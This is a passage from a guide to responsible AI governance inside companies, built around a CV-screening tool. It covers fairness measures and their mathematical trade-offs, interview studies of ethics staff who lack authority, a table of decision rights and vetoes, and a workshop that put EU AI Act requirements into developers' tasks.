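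The test data should resemble what the tool will meet in use, and should not include the applications that engineers used to adjust it. The evidence has to include the model version, because the model may have changed since the test. The owner should be a person or a post, not a department, so that someone is accountable if the test is late.

Without a **consequence** for failing the test, the team has a measurement but no rule. The second version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) sets several. If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, the team consults named reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until someone can close it. If it can't meet its criteria for reliability and safety, the team must reassess what the system is for. If evidence shows that a system doesn't work for an intended use, the team must either withdraw that use and tell customers, close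 the gap, or discontinue the system. The plan is the mildest of these consequences, and a team under pressure could write one and release the product anyway.

The same method works on public promises. Researchers have split the White House commitments into 30 indicators in order to score companies on them.

### Three published routes

A company can use an existing format instead of inventing its own. Microsoft's Standard, the engineering standard IEEE 7000 and the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue each offer a way to put principles into practice, and each has a different starting point.

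Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard divides six principles into 17 goals, each with its own requirements. The second fairness goal covers systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in areas such as finance, housing and employment, so it closely fits the CV-screening tool. The team identifies the groups at risk, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women. It checks whether its datasets include them and plans an evaluation. It also chooses a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the opportunity, as the Standard doesn't set one. After the evaluation, the team reconsiders the design to reduce the differences, documents any factors that justify those that remain, and publishes the remaining differences and these factors for customers.

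The 2022 text is a convenient model, but Microsoft has since restructured the Standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. The new version has one chapter for developing AI and another for deploying other companies' AI. It separates core requirements, which apply to every model, platform service or application, from scenario requirements for matters such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. This should make updates easier, because Microsoft can add a scenario without rewriting the core. A small company with one product may still find the older layout simpler.

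IEEE 7000 starts earlier, by identifying which values matter and to whom. IEEE (2021), a professional body for engineers, publishes it as a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, and the 2021 edition is still active. An organisation elicits values from selected stakeholders and ranks those values. It then derives ethical requirements from them and uses the requirements in a risk-based design process, keeping records that let anyone trace a feature back to the value behind it. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) issued an international version, numbered 24748-7000. The standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, so it will not help the example company choose a measure.

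Consulting the people affected by a hiring tool could help the company discover what to measure. Suppose the company interviews 20 people whom the tool rejected. Several might care less about their score than about never being told that software had read their CV. This would lead to a requirement to notify applicants, which no engineer had thought of. However, Mittelstadt observes that researchers have mostly tried such methods in universities, and that consulting stakeholders and settling their disagreements takes time and money that commercial teams may not want to spend.

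The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2024), by Qinghua Lu and colleagues, collects patterns for governance, the development process and the product itself, and describes the benefits and drawbacks of each. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. One product pattern is a switch that lets users turn an AI component off or limit it to suggestions. The catalogue is useful once a company knows its problem and is looking for a control to address it.

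| Route | Starts from | Produces | Leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Standard, 2022 version | Six principles | Goals and numbered requirements | The thresholds |
| IEEE 7000 | The values of people the system affects | Requirements that someone can trace to a value | The measures and thresholds |
| Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue | Recurring problems | Possible controls | Which problems matter, and how much |

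The example company could use interviews like those in IEEE 7000 to find out what applicants need, Microsoft's layout to write those needs down, and the catalogue for ideas on how to meet them. It should expect to adapt all three. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies and found that companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines, but that these are still poorly fitted to particular products, industries and ways of working.

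### Fairness in the screening tool

To write its bias test, the company collects 2,000 applications, 1,000 from each of groups A and B. Experienced recruiters judge 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B to be qualified. The tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 480 of 600 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
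| Unqualified applicants who pass | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| All applicants who pass | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |
| Qualified people among those who pass | 480 of 560 (85.7%) | 320 of 440 (72.7%) |

An engineer who compares error rates will call this tool fair, because it makes mistakes equally often in both groups. A lawyer who compares pass rates may disagree, because group B's pass rate divided by group A's is 0.786. Under a US federal guideline from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and the company's lawyers should check how agencies and courts treat it now. Eight more passes in group B would bring the ratio up to 0.8, so in a test of this size, sampling error alone could determine whether the ratio falls below the threshold. A recruiter might object that a pass is less reliable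 for group B.

The engineer, the lawyer and the recruiter have all done their sums correctly. They disagree because the groups contain different shares of qualified people, and some simple algebra shows why better engineering can't fix that. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants who pass, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants who pass. Then:

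pass rate = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives:

difference in pass rates = (*t* − *f*) × (difference in *p*)

In this example, the difference is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4), or 12 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if *t* equals *f*, which means the tool's results don't depend on qualifications. A more accurate tool does worse on the four-fifths guideline. A perfect one would pass 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.667.

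The recruiter's complaint runs into a similar limit, which Alexandra Chouldechova set out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper on tools that predict reoffending. Let *v* be the share of qualified people among those who pass. Then:

*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

Suppose the company wants *t* and *v* to be the same in both groups. Since *p* differs, *f* has to differ too, unless no unqualified applicant passes. To match group A's *t* and *v*, the tool would have to pass only 8.9% of the unqualified applicants in group B, compared with 20% in group A.

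Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: a given score means the same chance of being qualified in either group, qualified people get the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. All three can hold together only if the same share of each group is qualified or the prediction is perfect.

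The company therefore has to choose, and the choice affects a lot of people. Suppose it leaves group A as it is and changes the cut-off score for group B until one measure matches. The results might look like this:

| What matches group A | Qualified applicants in B who pass | Unqualified applicants in B who pass | Pass rate in B | Ratio to A's pass rate | Qualified people among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
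| Error rates | 320 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 44% | 0.786 | 72.7% |
| Pass rate | 360 of 400 | 200 of 600 | 56% | 1.0 | 64.3% |
| Reliability of a pass | 240 of 400 | 40 of 600 | 28% | 0.5 | 85.7% |

If the company made a pass equally reliable for both groups, 80 qualified people in group B would lose their chance of an interview, which is hard to defend in a tool the company advertises as fair. Equal pass rates would help qualified people in group B, but the company would need different cut-offs for the two groups. Since 1991, US law has banned employment tests from using different cut-offs based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Equal error rates have the most natural justification, because they give a qualified person the same chance of an interview in either group.

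That justification depends on the recruiters having judged correctly who is qualified. Suppose they marked 100 people in group B as unqualified because of gaps in their careers, but all 100 could do the job. The tool passes 20 of them, the same rate as for other applicants marked unqualified. Group B then has 500 qualified people, of whom 340 pass. Their true pass rate is 68%, against 80% in group A, but the test still shows 80% for both. Pass rates for all applicants don't depend on anyone's opinion of who is qualified, so comparing them can reveal a possible problem that error rates miss.

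For this reason the company uses both measures, with different consequences. Its requirement might read:

> Before each release, and whenever the supplier updates the model, the lead engineer for scoring runs the tool on the 2,000 test applications and files a dated report. If pass rates differ between groups by more than 5 percentage points among either qualified or unqualified applicants, the new version does not go to customers. If any group's overall pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's, the head of product investigates the cause, including how recruiters judged the test applications, and decides in writing whether to proceed.

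The current tool meets the first condition and triggers the second. The investigation may find that the tool misjudges career gaps, that the job descriptions include a requirement that has little to do with the work, or that nothing is wrong. Beside the policy requirement, the company records why it chose these measures, what it rejected, and who decided. If it had copied Microsoft's goal for employment systems, it would have adopted pass rates as its main measure, perhaps without noticing that it had a choice.

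### When principles conflict

Stanford HAI describes three studies of conflicts between principles. In one, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of facial images and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. For privacy they used differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can pick out an individual's data. This improved privacy on all four datasets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy. In some set-ups, accuracy fell by as much as 33 percentage points. Training for fairness worked only on the dataset with the greatest demographic imbalance. Showing the models more varied images had the mildest side effects, but no method improved all four properties.

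Some of the CSIRO scientists suggested federated learning as a way to reconcile privacy with reliability. In this approach, several institutions train a shared model by exchanging updates to it, so the underlying data never leaves them. But when Wasif and colleagues (2025) added stronger privacy protection to a federated model that detects Alzheimer's disease, accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data fared worse, with missed diagnoses rising by 21.4%. Two methods that protect privacy with encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

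The remaining study, by Cecchini and colleagues in 2024, scored 11 language models. GPT-4 came first for robustness and accuracy, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off, because the models differ in many ways and nobody tested how changing one property affected another. It is still a useful warning to buyers who compare suppliers on a single score.

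None of these studies involved hiring, so the example company can't use their figures. It can still apply their lesson, which is that engineers who change the tool to meet one requirement should rerun the tests for the others.

It also helps to ask whether a conflict is mathematically unavoidable or could be reduced by spending more. No amount of spending will make all the fairness measures agree while the groups differ in their qualifications. In the hospitals' case, encryption avoided some of the harm but cost more. Teams may not look for such options. Sanderson and colleagues found that when principles conflicted, the people they interviewed had often chosen one over the others without bringing together those affected to weigh the options. That is sometimes reasonable, as when one team gave up a little performance for a model whose predictions it could explain.

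For defence, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose in *From AI ethics principles to practices* that an independent ethics board, with members from several interested groups, should interpret the principles. A company of 400 people is unlikely to set up a board for every dispute, but it can ask someone outside the product team to read the options before a manager decides.

The company's conflict between testing for ethnic bias and collecting less personal data is mostly about cost. The company can pay 2,000 volunteers to submit CVs and state their ethnicity for the test alone, and store their answers where the scoring system can't read them. Ordinary applicants then give up no extra data. The manager who approves this should record the price, the options turned down and a date for reviewing the decision. The record should also note that paid volunteers may write better CVs than real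 applicants, who may be applying when tired after work.

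## Assigning owners, authority and budget

The example company's bias requirement lets the head of product decide whether to release a version in which one group's pass rate is low. But the head of product has a sales target and has probably promised customers a release date. The company could give the decision to someone without a sales target, but that person would need the authority to delay a release.

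Between 2019 and 2023, three groups of researchers interviewed people who worked on AI ethics inside companies, and most of these people could not delay anything.

### Responsibility without authority

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One said that volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. Several organisations set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

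For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at companies with at least 6,000 employees. Product teams were usually friendly, but the ethics staff could not order changes and had to rely on persuasion. One ethics worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on each team, so that person would be in the room when the results were presented. These tactics sometimes worked, but whether a problem got fixed depended on the personalities involved.

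By the time of the third study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), some companies had formal reviews. The study asked whether the new procedures changed products, using interviews with 26 people at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. Ethics staff had a lot of control over measuring problems but much less over fixing them. One, at a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team accepted its advice on other parts of the system but kept the disputed feature because it wanted to sell it.

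The law was the most effective means of getting responsible AI work done. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, it doesn't matter how much executives disagree. But work without legal backing suffers. Another interviewee said that fairness work is almost impossible to get done if it carries no near-term legal risk and would hurt the product's results. Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", a narrow set of fixes that companies can justify as compliance, product quality or crisis management.

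These studies are better evidence of how the problem works than of how common it is. The samples are small, and the researchers found many participants through referrals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Nearly all the interviewees worked on ethics, and product managers might describe the same disputes differently. Still, the three research groups heard similar accounts at different companies over about four years.

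### Deadlines, promotions and layoffs

Product teams had practical reasons to put off ethics work. Senior managers set launch dates, and product managers controlled the time and money. Ali and colleagues heard that teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when the only options were a hurried fix or a delay. An interviewee of Ahlawat and colleagues said that one hurried fix, a company-wide blocklist added before public demonstrations of new products, broke other systems at the company.

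Promotion criteria made this worse. Companies judged staff by measures such as revenue or monthly users, so an engineer who delayed a launch to check for bias could damage their career. One intern's job was to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Reorganisations are especially disruptive for people who rely on persuasion, since they lose the colleagues they have already won over.

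Layoffs could end the work. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed several people who lost their jobs before or after the interview. One company dismissed a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked someone else to carry on part of the work as a volunteer.

Some ethics teams responded by agreeing joint performance targets with product teams. The example company could do the same by tying part of the head of product's bonus to responsible AI. If the bonus depended on passing the bias test, the head of product would have a reason to want an easier test. It would be harder to abuse if it depended on running every required test on time and fixing problems by an agreed date, as long as somebody else decided when a problem was fixed.

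### Central teams and product staff

A central team can build one measuring tool for the whole company and apply the same standard everywhere, but it works at a distance from the products. One interviewee in the 2023 study had worked on a central team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so the team had to find products to work on.

Staff inside a product group learn about plans much earlier. They also see more of the everyday decisions and trade-offs where, Deng and colleagues observe, responsible AI happens. But they usually answer to the manager whose deadline they may need to delay. Product groups can also make bad decisions when left to themselves. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of teams that designed their own ethics fixes without consulting specialists, who sometimes had to redo them.

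Large companies can combine the two. Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI, leaders in each division who implement policy changes, and "champions" in product groups who help with daily work. The company's president and its chief technology officer jointly lead a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, which meets every quarter. A board committee oversees the programme. Teams also have to notify the central office of any sensitive use, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission. Sensitive uses include those with a consequential effect on someone's life opportunities, which would probably cover a hiring tool.

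In the year to June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. An outsider can't judge the reviewers' influence from these totals without knowing how many reviews changed, delayed or stopped a release.

A company of 400 people can't copy this structure and doesn't need to. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, describes companies that first gave the work to existing employees and later hired senior managers. The example company could appoint one full-time responsible AI lead. An engineer and a designer from the product team could each spend one day a week on this work, with their managers reducing their other tasks to match.

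### Reporting lines

If the lead reports to the legal department, product teams are likely to take the lead's instructions seriously, for the reason the interviewees gave in 2023. But the work may become limited to compliance. Some of those interviewees said legal work had displaced projects on explaining AI decisions and giving users more control.

A responsible AI lead in an engineering department has better access to systems, data and release plans, and can add a fairness measure to the tools that engineers already use for testing. One ethics worker who did this found that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem. A lead whose boss has a launch deadline is in a weak position to solve it.

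The board is the most independent choice, but directors meet only a few times a year and know little about product details. It is better suited to hearing appeals than to daily supervision.

Organisations have no standard reporting line for their most senior AI governance role. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) surveyed 351 organisations in six regions. Of the 282 that answered a question about this, 48 named the chief risk officer, 32 the chief information or technology officer, 30 a human resources executive, 29 the board and 27 the chief executive. The most common answer, from 79 organisations, was "not sure". If senior managers don't know whom the role reports to, engineers who want to raise a concern probably don't know either.

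The example company chooses its general counsel as lead because the EU AI Act classifies the tool as high-risk. The job description also covers requirements that no law imposes, such as accurate explanations, so that the work isn't limited to legal compliance. The lead meets a named board member every quarter without other managers present.

### Advice, vetoes and who can overrule them

An advisory review body gives its opinion and leaves the decision to the product team. Product managers know more about customers, costs and technical limits, and some ethics staff prefer this arrangement. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that it was right for product managers to make the final decision, even though they sometimes compromised ethics for speed. Teams may also be more open with an adviser than with someone who can stop their work, but they can ignore the advice when they are under pressure.

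A deciding body can refuse approval, so it has to understand products well enough to refuse sensibly. It can also delay every release if it has too few members or meets too rarely.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes both decision-making and advisory bodies. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central expert reviews and other launch forums. The AGI Futures Council is advisory, even though its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. It gives recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence.

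Proposals differ on how widely to share a veto. Rakova and colleagues followed their interviews with a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to stop an AI system, and wanted that decision to be final. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues instead for concentrated veto power, because spreading responsibility over legal, audit, compliance and operations can slow the response when a model fails. Neither proposal comes with evidence from companies that tried it.

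A company can share the power to suspend an AI tool without slowing its response, as long as it doesn't require everyone to agree. If either of two managers can suspend the tool alone, the company responds faster than if only one manager could, since that manager may be on holiday. Requiring both to sign causes delay. The company can therefore let several people suspend a tool and make it harder to restart.

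A veto that nobody can overrule suits a small company less well, because one mistaken halt could lose it an important customer. But a veto is worthless if anyone senior can quietly reverse it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on how AI companies should govern the advanced systems they use internally, proposes that a working team report to an oversight board that makes the final decision. It warns that the board's value depends on who can overrule its decisions or disband it, and gives the example of OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

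### What had changed by 2026

The number of AI governance roles in companies grew by 17% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI figures cited by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Protection for staff who raise concerns has also improved in some places. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues had left a company for fear of having to become a whistleblower without protection. Microsoft, for example, has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Stanford HAI's policy brief on the interviews, argued that regulation could give managers a reason to put ethics first. The AI Act now does this for hiring tools in Europe.

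Power to approve or veto AI systems has not become a standard part of senior AI governance roles. In *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, only 58 of 285 organisations, about one in five, said their most senior AI governance role had this power. Another 113 described the role as advisory but influential, 56 as limited to documentation and compliance, and 39 as symbolic, while 19 weren't sure. The true share with this power may be lower, because the study looked for organisations that visibly used AI or had shown an interest in governing it, and respondents were describing their own employers.

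*The AI Governance Gap*, a May 2026 survey by the AAA-ICDR Institute, covers 500 senior legal, technology and executive leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. The institute belongs to the American Arbitration Association, which provides private dispute resolution. Of the respondents, 87% had formal AI governance principles or policies, but only 22% said these worked effectively in practice. Formal governance covered development and testing at 72% of organisations, but it covered the decision on whether a system was ready to deploy at only 37%.

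When asked what most distinguished effective governance, 68% of respondents chose strong collaboration between legal, technical and business teams, but only 11% called their own legal and technical teams highly collaborative. IT took part in governance decisions at 80% of organisations, but legal and compliance staff at only 35%.

Organisations that the institute calls more mature, meaning that they use a lot of AI, also had better procedures. Among those with extensive AI deployment, 63% had a clear process for escalating incidents, compared with 3% of those with limited deployment. But a company with dozens of systems has had more incidents, and so has more reason to write an escalation process, whether or not its governance is good. The 68% figure is also weaker than it looks, because it records what leaders believe makes the difference, and nobody compared the decisions of collaborative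 and uncollaborative companies.

Surprisingly, only 6% chose adequate resources as the main difference. The institute concludes that the failure to put governance into practice is not a resources problem, but that goes too far. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reports IAPP research in which 48% of companies said they lacked sufficient budget and resources, the same share that named this obstacle in the AI Index survey. The questions differ, since a company can need money even if money isn't what sets the best companies apart. The answers may also depend on who was asked, because executives who set the budget are less likely to blame it than the ethics staff who told Ali and colleagues that they had to ask product teams to pay for relabelling a dataset.

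### Signs of an owner without power

Records of past reviews are better evidence of an owner's authority than a job title. Someone could take the last 20 reviews and count how many led to a design change, a delay or a limit on use. If none did, the reviews are probably a formality. Teams may instead be fixing problems before the review, in which case earlier versions of the product should show the fixes. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

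A lack of complaints does not mean that an organisation has no ethical problems. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that there had been no need to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and ethical problems rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

The company can easily measure late consultation by comparing, for each project, the date when the team first contacted the owner with the date when it fixed the design. A senior lawyer at a pharmaceutical company told the AAA-ICDR Institute that the digital team often gets 70% of the way through planning a new system before legal staff join. By then, switching to different data or deciding not to use AI at all means throwing work away.

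An owner with no budget has to ask for money from the teams whose work needs checking. At the example company, the bias test needs 2,000 volunteers, and paying them €30 each costs €60,000. Experienced recruiters then judge the applications, which adds €20,000 at ten minutes per application and €60 an hour. With another €20,000 for unexpected investigations, the lead needs about €100,000 a year on top of salaries. If that money sits in the head of product's budget, the head of product could cancel the test to save money after a bad quarter for sales, even though nobody had decided to abandon fairness.

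### Decision rights at the example company

The company writes down who can decide what. It also changes the bias requirement so that the head of product still investigates a low pass rate, but the responsible AI lead makes the decision.

| Decision | Who decides | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Add or change a requirement | Responsible AI lead, after consulting the head of product | Chief executive |
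| Release a version that meets every requirement | Head of product | Responsible AI lead |
| Release a version when a group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's | Responsible AI lead, after the investigation | Chief executive |
| Release a version that fails a requirement | Chief executive, with written advice from the responsible AI lead | The board |
| Suspend scoring for one customer or all of them | Head of product or responsible AI lead, acting alone | Chief executive |
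| Restart scoring | Head of product and responsible AI lead together | Chief executive |
| Spend the testing budget | Responsible AI lead | Chief executive |
| Cut the testing budget or dismiss the responsible AI lead | Chief executive, with the board's consent | Nobody |

Anyone who overrules a decision must give reasons in writing, and the board sees them at its next meeting. Nobody in the company can waive a legal duty. The general counsel takes over the lead's powers when the lead is on holiday or ill, so that someone can still veto a release.

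One person can suspend scoring, but restarting it takes two, because leaving a faulty tool running does more harm than suspending a sound one. During a needless suspension, recruiters have to read CVs themselves for a few days. A faulty tool left running scores about 1,400 applications a day, and some of those applicants will lose an interview they can't get back.

If the table had been in place during the dispute over bulk rejection, the sales manager could still have promised the feature to a customer, but the head of product could not have released it while the company's rule required recruiters to open each CV. The chief executive might still have sided with the customer, but would then have had to sign the decision and explain it to the board.

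## Getting requirements into the daily work of engineers

The decision rights at the example company take effect when somebody proposes a release. It would take less work to influence engineers' choices earlier, as they make them. The simplest method is to show engineers a code of ethics and ask them to follow it, as researchers did in the experiment that Munn cites.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

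McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran that experiment with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant read about a fictional company they had just joined as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company built its culture on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

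Everyone then answered 11 vignettes, short descriptions of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. Seven were based on questions developers had posted in an online forum. In one, the participant could copy data onto a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any vignette. One vignette was about writing software to evade a test, as in the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen hid its diesel cars' true emissions from inspectors. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

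The experiment has limits. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a vaguer statement rather than with no statement. With only about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. It also measured what participants said they would do, not what they did. McNamara and colleagues cite eight earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields, and in six of them people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. The experiment is still good evidence against relying on a code alone, as is the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites.

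Knowing about a real case may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This comparison is weaker than the main one because students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more cautious anyway. But the example company could easily try spending an hour on a real discrimination case about hiring software.

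Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the researchers' university, that keeping a code of ethics up to date was admirable, and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

### What has changed since

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two used controlled experiments. There is now a lot of evidence about what people in industry say about responsible AI, but very little about which methods change their decisions.

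In the earlier studies, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had often did so after a public incident or after finding a bias by chance. Since 2023, more developers have described established testing procedures and specialised jobs, such as responsible AI engineer or policy analyst. Many now use free toolkits that calculate fairness measures, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, which few had heard of before 2022. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

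Some of the best evidence for growing awareness comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, whereas most other comparisons involve different people at different companies. As companies create more responsible AI jobs, researchers also find it easier to recruit people who hold them, and those people are likely to have procedures to describe. The evidence is also mostly Western, since 130 of the studies included participants from the United States and only 9 included any from Asia. Most of it concerns older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI.

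Skills have not kept up with awareness. More than 120 of the papers report that even people responsible for this work lacked expertise or training. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring people's sex in the data. That would do little for a CV-screening tool, because a CV can also reveal sex through a first name or maternity leave. Balayn and others found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that a model was fair. The example company has some protection against this because it wrote down its measures, and its reasons for choosing them, before it saw any results.

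More than 120 papers also describe weak support from employers, as did the ethics staff who spoke to Ali and colleagues. A few studies looked at fields already covered by anti-discrimination or privacy law, including human resources. Companies in those fields often formally required fairness testing but seldom gave anyone the expertise or systematic help to do it. The example company could easily end up with a well-drafted bias requirement and nobody who has time to run the test.

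More than 100 of the 161 papers mention poorly fitted tools and guidelines. Fairness toolkits mostly examine a finished model's predictions and give little help in deciding what the model should predict or which data to use. Nineteen of the papers propose something designed for a particular product, industry or stage of work.

Deng and colleagues recommend building responsible AI into existing company processes such as product reviews, experiment tracking and model evaluation. They also warn about symbolic compliance, citing Edelman's research on how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law. Human resources departments, which are now the example company's customers, set up procedures that courts could accept as evidence of good faith, even where the underlying practices stayed the same.

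### A workshop at an AI start-up

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tried to build requirements into existing work at the start-up where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The firm makes software that supports training and work in industrial settings. None of its products counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its managers wanted to be ready in case a future one did. The pair used action research, in which researchers study an organisation while helping it to change.

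They condensed the articles of the Act that matter most to developers into 14 requirements, leaving out duties that fall mainly on managers or outside assessors. Jarvers then went through the list with the chief technology officer to adapt it to the firm's products.

The workshop took place in November 2025 and lasted 90 minutes, the most time management would pay for. Jarvers fitted it into a two-day planning meeting that remote developers were already travelling to the office to attend. Three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner took part. They split into three groups and wrote down, for each requirement, what they already did, what the product needed and what they could do next. All eight then placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort.

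Afterwards the researchers worked out actions for all 14 requirements and agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. They entered the actions as tickets in Jira, the system the developers already used to manage their tasks. A ticket describes one piece of work, who will do it and how to tell when it is finished.

The researchers saw three patterns in how the developers regarded the requirements. They followed one example of each for eight weeks.

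| Pattern | Example | Work involved | Developers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Keeping logs of what the AI does | About 32 hours | Helps them trace errors that customers report |
| Existing practice | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | About 2 hours | The chatbot's name, icon and opening message already do this |
| Perceived paperwork | Technical documentation | About 8 hours on diagrams of the system | "Negligible" benefit beyond compliance |

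The logging requirement was popular because the developers already wanted logs for debugging. They ran into a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because an important customer deadline was close. They finished in time, but the logs identified only the customer organisation. For certain high-risk systems, the Act also requires logs to identify the individual who checked a result. Debugging didn't need that information, and recording it would have meant changing how people log in and might have conflicted with privacy. When developers want only part of a requirement for their own purposes, they may leave out the rest.

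Three of the 14 requirements seemed like paperwork to the developers: technical documentation, data governance and risk management. This was partly because they disliked formal processes. They already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code, and thought a formal risk process would mainly serve auditors. The law was also unclear. Under the Act, small firms are to get a simplified documentation template, but the European Commission had still not published it, so the team didn't know whether to write the full version or wait. And because the firm doesn't train its own models, the developers struggled to see what the data governance rules required them to do.

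During the workshop, participants began to ask who benefits from each requirement. They gave high impact scores to requirements that helped users or developers, and low scores to those that mainly helped auditors and regulators. The scores explain a lot about the participants' motivation, but they are a poor guide to each requirement's importance because no regulator or customer took part. At the example company, the list of possible harms to applicants belongs to risk management. Participants in a workshop there might rate the list as paperwork, even though the bias test depends on it.

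The workshop made governance work more meaningful to participants, and some came to view it more favourably. One wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". But the workshop didn't give them any more time for the work, and in a survey at the end, seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources.

The study can't show how long the better attitudes lasted or whether the workshop caused the progress. It had no comparison team, and the chief technology officer might have achieved as much by entering 14 tickets in Jira without a workshop. Jarvers had designed and led the session and had a professional interest in its success. The survey also asked for names, which gave participants a reason to be polite to a colleague. An outside co-facilitator took notes, and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection to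 the firm, questioned Jarvers's interpretations every week. Those precautions help, but the study covered only one small, willing firm. It is most useful as a detailed account of a method that other companies can copy cheaply, and of the problems that arose in using it.

### Putting requirements where engineers already look

The example company copies the method. Its responsible AI lead takes the list of 22 requirements to the product team's next planning meeting, where they decide together at what point in the work to introduce each one.

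| Requirement | Where it enters the work |
|---|---|
| Pass rates must not differ too much between groups | An automated test |
| The recruiter must open each CV before the Reject button becomes active | An automated test of the button, and a question in design reviews |
| The product lead revises the list of harms before the tool enters a new country | A task that blocks the ticket for launching there |
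| A rejected applicant can report an error and have the application reconsidered | A ticket to build the form, then a design review |

Automated tests suit anything a computer can check, because they run even when everyone is busy. A blocking task suits work that has to happen once, before a particular event. Design reviews suit questions of judgement and should happen early enough for the answers to change the design.

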